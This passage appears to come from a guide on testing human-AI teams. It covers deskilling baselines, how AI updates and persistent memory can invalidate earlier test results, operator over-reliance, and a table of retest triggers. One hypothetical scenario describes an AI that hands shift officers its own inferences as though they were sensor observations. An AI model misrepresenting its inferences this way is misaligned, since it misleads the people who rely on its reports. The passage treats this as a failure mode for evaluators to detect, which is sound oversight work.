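In the Polish figures, whether the AI appears to help depends on the baseline. The rate with AI was 25.3%, which is 2.9 percentage points above the unaided rate in the same months (22.4%) but 3.1 points below the unaided rate before the AI was introduced (28.4%). Either difference could be due to chance, but a real fall in unaided skill would also make the AI look better in the same-month comparison, by lowering the unaided rate.

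Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could explain part of the benefit reported in randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy. They cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. If unaided detection in those trials had fallen by 6 points because the doctors were also using the AI, the gain over their earlier performance would have been 2.1 points. Nobody has shown that it fell by that much, and the Norwegian results give reason to doubt that it did. Still, a trial should report how long its participants had used the AI before their unaided scores were measured.

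The right baseline depends on the decision. To predict what would happen if the AI stopped tomorrow, a hospital needs its current staff's unaided score. If it is deciding whether adopting the AI was a mistake, it needs the unaided score from before adoption. The difference between the two scores is a loss caused by adoption, and retraining might recover some of it. Replaying a past storm with planners who have used SMART every day for a year likewise measures what they can do now, which may be less than they could do before.

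A score can also become outdated because traffic has grown or the rules have changed. To separate these effects from loss of skill, evaluators can test a similar site that never adopted the AI. Suppose controllers at both sites score 80% unaided, and two years later the score is 74% at the site with the AI and 78% at the site without it. Heavier traffic probably explains about 2 points of the 6-point fall, and the other 4 may come from using the AI.

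An organisation should therefore record unaided scores before it introduces the AI, because it can't collect that baseline afterwards. It should also keep some scenarios for later tests, disguised in the same way as the paired ones in a crossover.

Most of today's operators learned to do the work by hand, and they may recover from AI failures by using skills that their successors will never have. The Polish doctors, for example, had an average of more than 27 years' experience. If a tool passes its failure test with such people, the organisation needs to repeat the test with recruits who have always had the AI. Recruits who fail would need more than refresher training, because they would never have learned the skills in the first place.

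### How long a result stays valid

The AI changes over time, as the people do, and an update that improves the AI can make the team worse. Suppose an AI gives 10 wrong answers in 100 cases, all about storms partly outside radar coverage. Controllers have learned to distrust it in those cases and catch 8 of the 10 errors, so the team gets 98 cases right. An update reduces the errors to 6, but they now occur where the controllers don't expect them, and only one is caught. The team's score falls from 98 to 95, although the AI's rises from 90 to 94.

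Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that these commonly treat a test result as valid until someone formally changes the system. This suits software whose behaviour depends only on its version. But an AI agent can also behave differently after someone changes its instructions or tools or, if it keeps memory between sessions, even when nobody has altered anything.

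In one scenario, an AI maintains the military operational picture while officers change shifts. It gives each new officer its earlier observations and inferences without marking which are which. If it wrongly inferred on Monday that a ship had turned north, Wednesday's officer may think a sensor recorded the turn. The software version hasn't changed since evaluators tested it, so normal procedures don't require a new test. Freezing the memory would keep the AI closer to the tested system, but it would also remove the continuity between shifts that the officers need.

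Evaluators can test such a system by saving copies of its memory after a day, a week and a month of service, then loading each copy before running the same scenarios. If crews reach a valid decision in time in 90% of scenarios with a fresh memory, 89% after a week and 78% after a month, the fresh-memory result doesn't hold for a month of use. The organisation could clear the memory every week, but it should then check how much useful information crews lose each time.

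Richard and colleagues identify supervision by operators as another weak point in current testing, but they don't assess it, for two reasons. Supervision depends on the operator and the AI together, and the testing practices they reviewed did not include the necessary studies with people. Judging whether operators rely on an AI appropriately also requires knowing how well it currently performs. For example, accepting 95% of an AI's advice might be sensible when 96% of it is right but dangerous after that figure has dropped to 80%. Their findings about how to assure the AI therefore don't establish that a person can supervise it. For that, an organisation needs its own tests of operators working with the AI, including when the AI fails.

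A rising approval rate doesn't answer the question either. Like the radiologists' falling rejection rate, it may only mean that people have stopped checking. Evaluators can test for this in a simulator by including advice they know is wrong. If operators used to reject 8 out of 10 such recommendations and now reject 3, they have become less careful.

### When to repeat the comparison

Richard and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when evidence that will become outdated expires, and naming someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. That person needs a list of events that trigger a new test, though few of these events require repeating the whole comparison.

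| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, instructions, tools or data source | AI alone on stored scenarios; joint runs if the number or kind of errors changes |
| Memory older than any tested | Joint runs with a copy of the current memory |
| A marked change in how often operators accept advice | Joint runs with known wrong advice |
| New airspace, equipment, patients or enemy tactics | All three conditions |
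| Many new operators who have never worked without the AI | Unaided runs and the failure test |
| An incident in which nobody noticed an AI error | The failure test, with that error included |
| A fixed date, such as one year after the last test | A small sample from every condition and the failure test |

Retesting on a fixed date is meant to catch slow changes, such as gradual loss of skill, that produce no obvious event. A lack of accidents since the last test is a poor reason to postpone the next one because, by the 3/n rule, a short period without accidents rules out only high accident rates.

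Evaluators can easily rerun the AI alone, but a small rerun can miss an important change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in valid plans from 90% to 85%, they need about 690 independent scenarios for each version. Running both versions on the same scenarios usually reduces that number. Evaluators should keep the scenarios hidden from the developers.

The organisation also needs to decide in advance what to do if a result expires before the new test is ready. It could go back to the last tested version, limit the AI to routine work or have a second person check its advice. If staff have to work without the AI, the latest unaided scores show how much traffic they can safely handle.
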